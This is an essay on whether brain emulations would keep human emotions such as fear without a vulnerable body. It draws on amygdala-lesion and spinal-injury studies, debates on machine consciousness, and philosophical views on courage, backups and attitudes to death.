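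S.M. could still feel one kind of fear, the fear of suffocating. *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (University of Iowa, 2013) describes an experiment in which she and two other women with damaged amygdalas took one breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, gasping and trying to tear off their masks, compared with three of 12 healthy participants. If both groups had been equally prone to panic, all three patients would have been among the six people who panicked only about 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may help hold panic back.

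The women had shown no fear before they inhaled the gas, whereas many healthy participants were already sweating. The Psychologist asks whether the patients' panic was what other people call fear, but notes that S.M. uses the word correctly and can recognise fear in others.

Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, later injected the other two women, who are identical twins, with a drug that makes the heart race and usually causes breathlessness. Both became anxious. One panicked and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, while the other didn't panic and felt no breathlessness. Four of 15 healthy women also panicked. With only two patients, the difference could have several causes, but it fits the idea that this kind of fear depends on feeling the body's distress.

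Fear therefore seems to have at least two sources. An emulation with a working amygdala but no bodily signals would be almost the reverse of S.M. It would probably still fear snakes but might never panic about its breathing, unless its brain interpreted the missing signals from its lungs as suffocation.

### Emotion after spinal cord injury

People with spinal injuries are a closer match for such an emulation, because most grew up with normal bodily signals and suddenly lost many of those signals as adults. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 injured men. Many said their anger and fear had become weaker, especially if the injury was high on the spine and so cut off more of the body. But they were comparing their present feelings with memories, often years old. In 2002 Pilar Cobos's team tested 19 people with spinal injuries and found no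 general loss of emotion.

*Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a later study in which people with complete spinal cord injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to scenes that provoke fear or anger. There is also some evidence of reduced empathy. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with complete injuries scored lower than healthy people on questions about concern for others and taking their perspective. But chronic pain also made participants less inclined to respond helpfully, so the missing signals from the body may not be the main cause.

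These studies suggest that adults keep most of their emotions, though anger and fear may weaken. An emulation could lose more, because its operator could stop all signals from the body at once. This has never happened to a person who could describe the result. *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries* explains that a spinal cord injury interrupts only some of the pathways from the internal organs, depending on where and how complete it is. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, doesn't pass through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood.

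### Feelings and a body that can be harmed

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that feelings express how well the body is doing, and that people need them to make good decisions. In the 1990s his colleagues had people choose cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but led to even larger losses. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks and learned to avoid them. Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes did not sweat beforehand and did not learn to avoid those decks.

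If these bodily reactions guide choices, an emulation without a body might make poor decisions. But in 2001 Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll found that people with high spinal injuries did as well at the card game as uninjured people. Damasio's theory allows for this, because he thinks the brain can also imitate a bodily reaction without involving the body. An emulation would have a copy of whatever circuits do this. It is less clear whether these circuits would stay accurate after years without real reactions to imitate.

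In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) extend the argument to machines. They say AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals these are. A living thing has a goal of its own, to keep its body within the limits it needs to survive. Man and Damasio propose soft-bodied robots that can sense damage and regulate their own condition, and think such robots might acquire something equivalent to feelings. Damasio told Science News that conscious robots would need "a bit of vulnerability". On this view, an emulation might keep its feelings if it had to maintain the condition of a body, perhaps even a simulated one.

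Seth goes further in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he suspects that only living things can be conscious. He bases this on the view that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals, and that emotions come from predictions it uses to regulate the body. This regulation extends to single neurons, which must constantly maintain themselves to stay alive. Some may fire partly to prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside them. Simulating a storm doesn't make a computer wet, and Seth sees no reason to assume that simulating a brain would make it feel anything.

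If Seth is right, a simulated body would not make an emulation conscious, because it would be no more alive than a simulated brain. His argument is only about consciousness, so an accurate enough emulation might still avoid simulated cliffs and say that it was afraid, but it would feel no fear. Seth also says he has not disproved the opposing view that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

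Critics have attacked several steps in Seth's argument. A commenter on the forum post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Whether a simulated brain really feels then depends on whether feeling is more like adding or getting wet, and the storm example can't settle that. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks it relies too heavily on prediction. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, asks exactly what living things have that computers lack and why it should matter, and finds neither of the two main answers fully convincing.

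### Courage, compassion and caution

Even if an emulation kept all its feelings, losing its vulnerability might undermine some of its virtues. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum explores this idea through the immortal gods of Greek myth and through Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and sails home to his ageing wife. She argues that courage means facing serious harm for something worthwhile, so beings who risk nothing serious have little use for it. Their love for each other would also differ from ours, because no god's child faces the danger that makes a human parent sit up with a sick child.

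Compassion is less clearly tied to having a vulnerable body. Rousseau thought that kings lack pity for their subjects because they never expect to suffer as their subjects do. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum agrees that people feel compassion more readily when they recognise that the same thing could happen to them, but she doesn't think this is necessary. Danziger's patients are some evidence for her view.

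Values can also outlast the needs that produced them. Someone who went hungry as a child may hate to see food thrown away 60 years later, when they have plenty of money. An emulated nurse could go on caring about patients' pain after she stopped feeling any herself. She would still have reasons to be cautious. If she crashed while driving a robot van, she would lose at most the time since her last backup, but she could kill a pedestrian.

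S.M.'s case shows that courage is hard to judge from behavior. Two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition found her resilient and even "heroic". But if courage requires overcoming fear, she was not being brave when she stayed calm as a man held a knife to her throat. An emulation without fear might act as a brave person would, but its friends could reasonably feel that something had changed.

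Nussbaum later moved away from the idea that human values need death. People who could not die could still fail, lose friends or see their work destroyed, and would need courage to face these things. An emulation would face all of them, and some new dangers.

### Why an emulation would not be invulnerable

Backups protect best against accidents that affect one machine. Suppose an emulation has three copies, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is

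0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million.

But suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the owner deletes every copy or that one piece of malicious software destroys them all. That risk is a thousand times greater than the risk of losing all three copies in separate accidents, and a fourth copy held by the same owner would not reduce it.

An emulation could also suffer harms that a person with a human body cannot. A thief could copy it and force the copy to work, or mistreat thousands of copies at once. An owner could alter its memories or values, even removing its wish to object, or pause it for 50 years while its friends died. A company could stop paying for the hardware that runs it.

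The fears humans evolved are poorly matched to the dangers an emulation would face. A simulated spider might trigger instinctive fear in an emulation, but a change in who owns the emulation would not. Reducing every kind of fear would therefore be a mistake, because an emulation would benefit from less fear of heights but more concern about who has its password.

### Attitudes to death

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. An em with a small task might make a copy of itself that works for a few hours and then ends, or retires to a much slower computer. Hanson suggests that many ems would see such an ending less as a death than as being unable to remember a party the night before, because a nearly identical copy carries on and few memories are lost.

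He also expects employers to copy the workers who are most willing to live this way. Suppose 1,000 people become ems and only one is comfortable with short-lived copies. If employers make 9,000 copies of that one and none of the others, about 90% of ems will share that person's attitude. Attitudes to death among ems could therefore change quickly without anyone changing their mind or any operator editing a brain.

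A particular copy might still be terrified, because it has a human brain with the usual fear of death. In its last minutes it may think that another copy's survival does nothing for it, and people disagree about whether it would be mistaken. Hanson's comparison is much more persuasive for a copy that has lived for an hour than for one that has spent ten years making its own friends.

### How a constraint artifact can belong to a person's character

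Fear, disgust and hunger may be set at levels that no longer suit an emulation, but they are still part of the person. An anxious father who checks every lock twice may have inherited his anxiety from ancestors who lived among predators, but his daughter knows him by that habit. The same anxiety may also make him careful with other people's feelings, so an operator who reduced his fear could change both the habit and the care.

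The value discordance between what evolution favoured and what people want is a reason to keep the trait here. A trait doesn't become bad just because the reasons it evolved no longer apply, since those reasons never made it good. The father might be glad to lose his fear of flying but want to keep his worry about his daughter, even if both are equally out of date.

An operator could ask him whether to remove the fear, but his answer might depend on whether he still had it. Before the change, he might say that he would never want to stop worrying about her. Afterwards, he might feel relieved and wonder why he had ever objected. S.M. wasn't distressed by her lack of fear, but she still wasn't safe. It would be better to ask him while he still has the fear, and to keep an unaltered copy so that the decision could be reversed. However, restoring that copy would end the man who had come to prefer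 his life without the fear.
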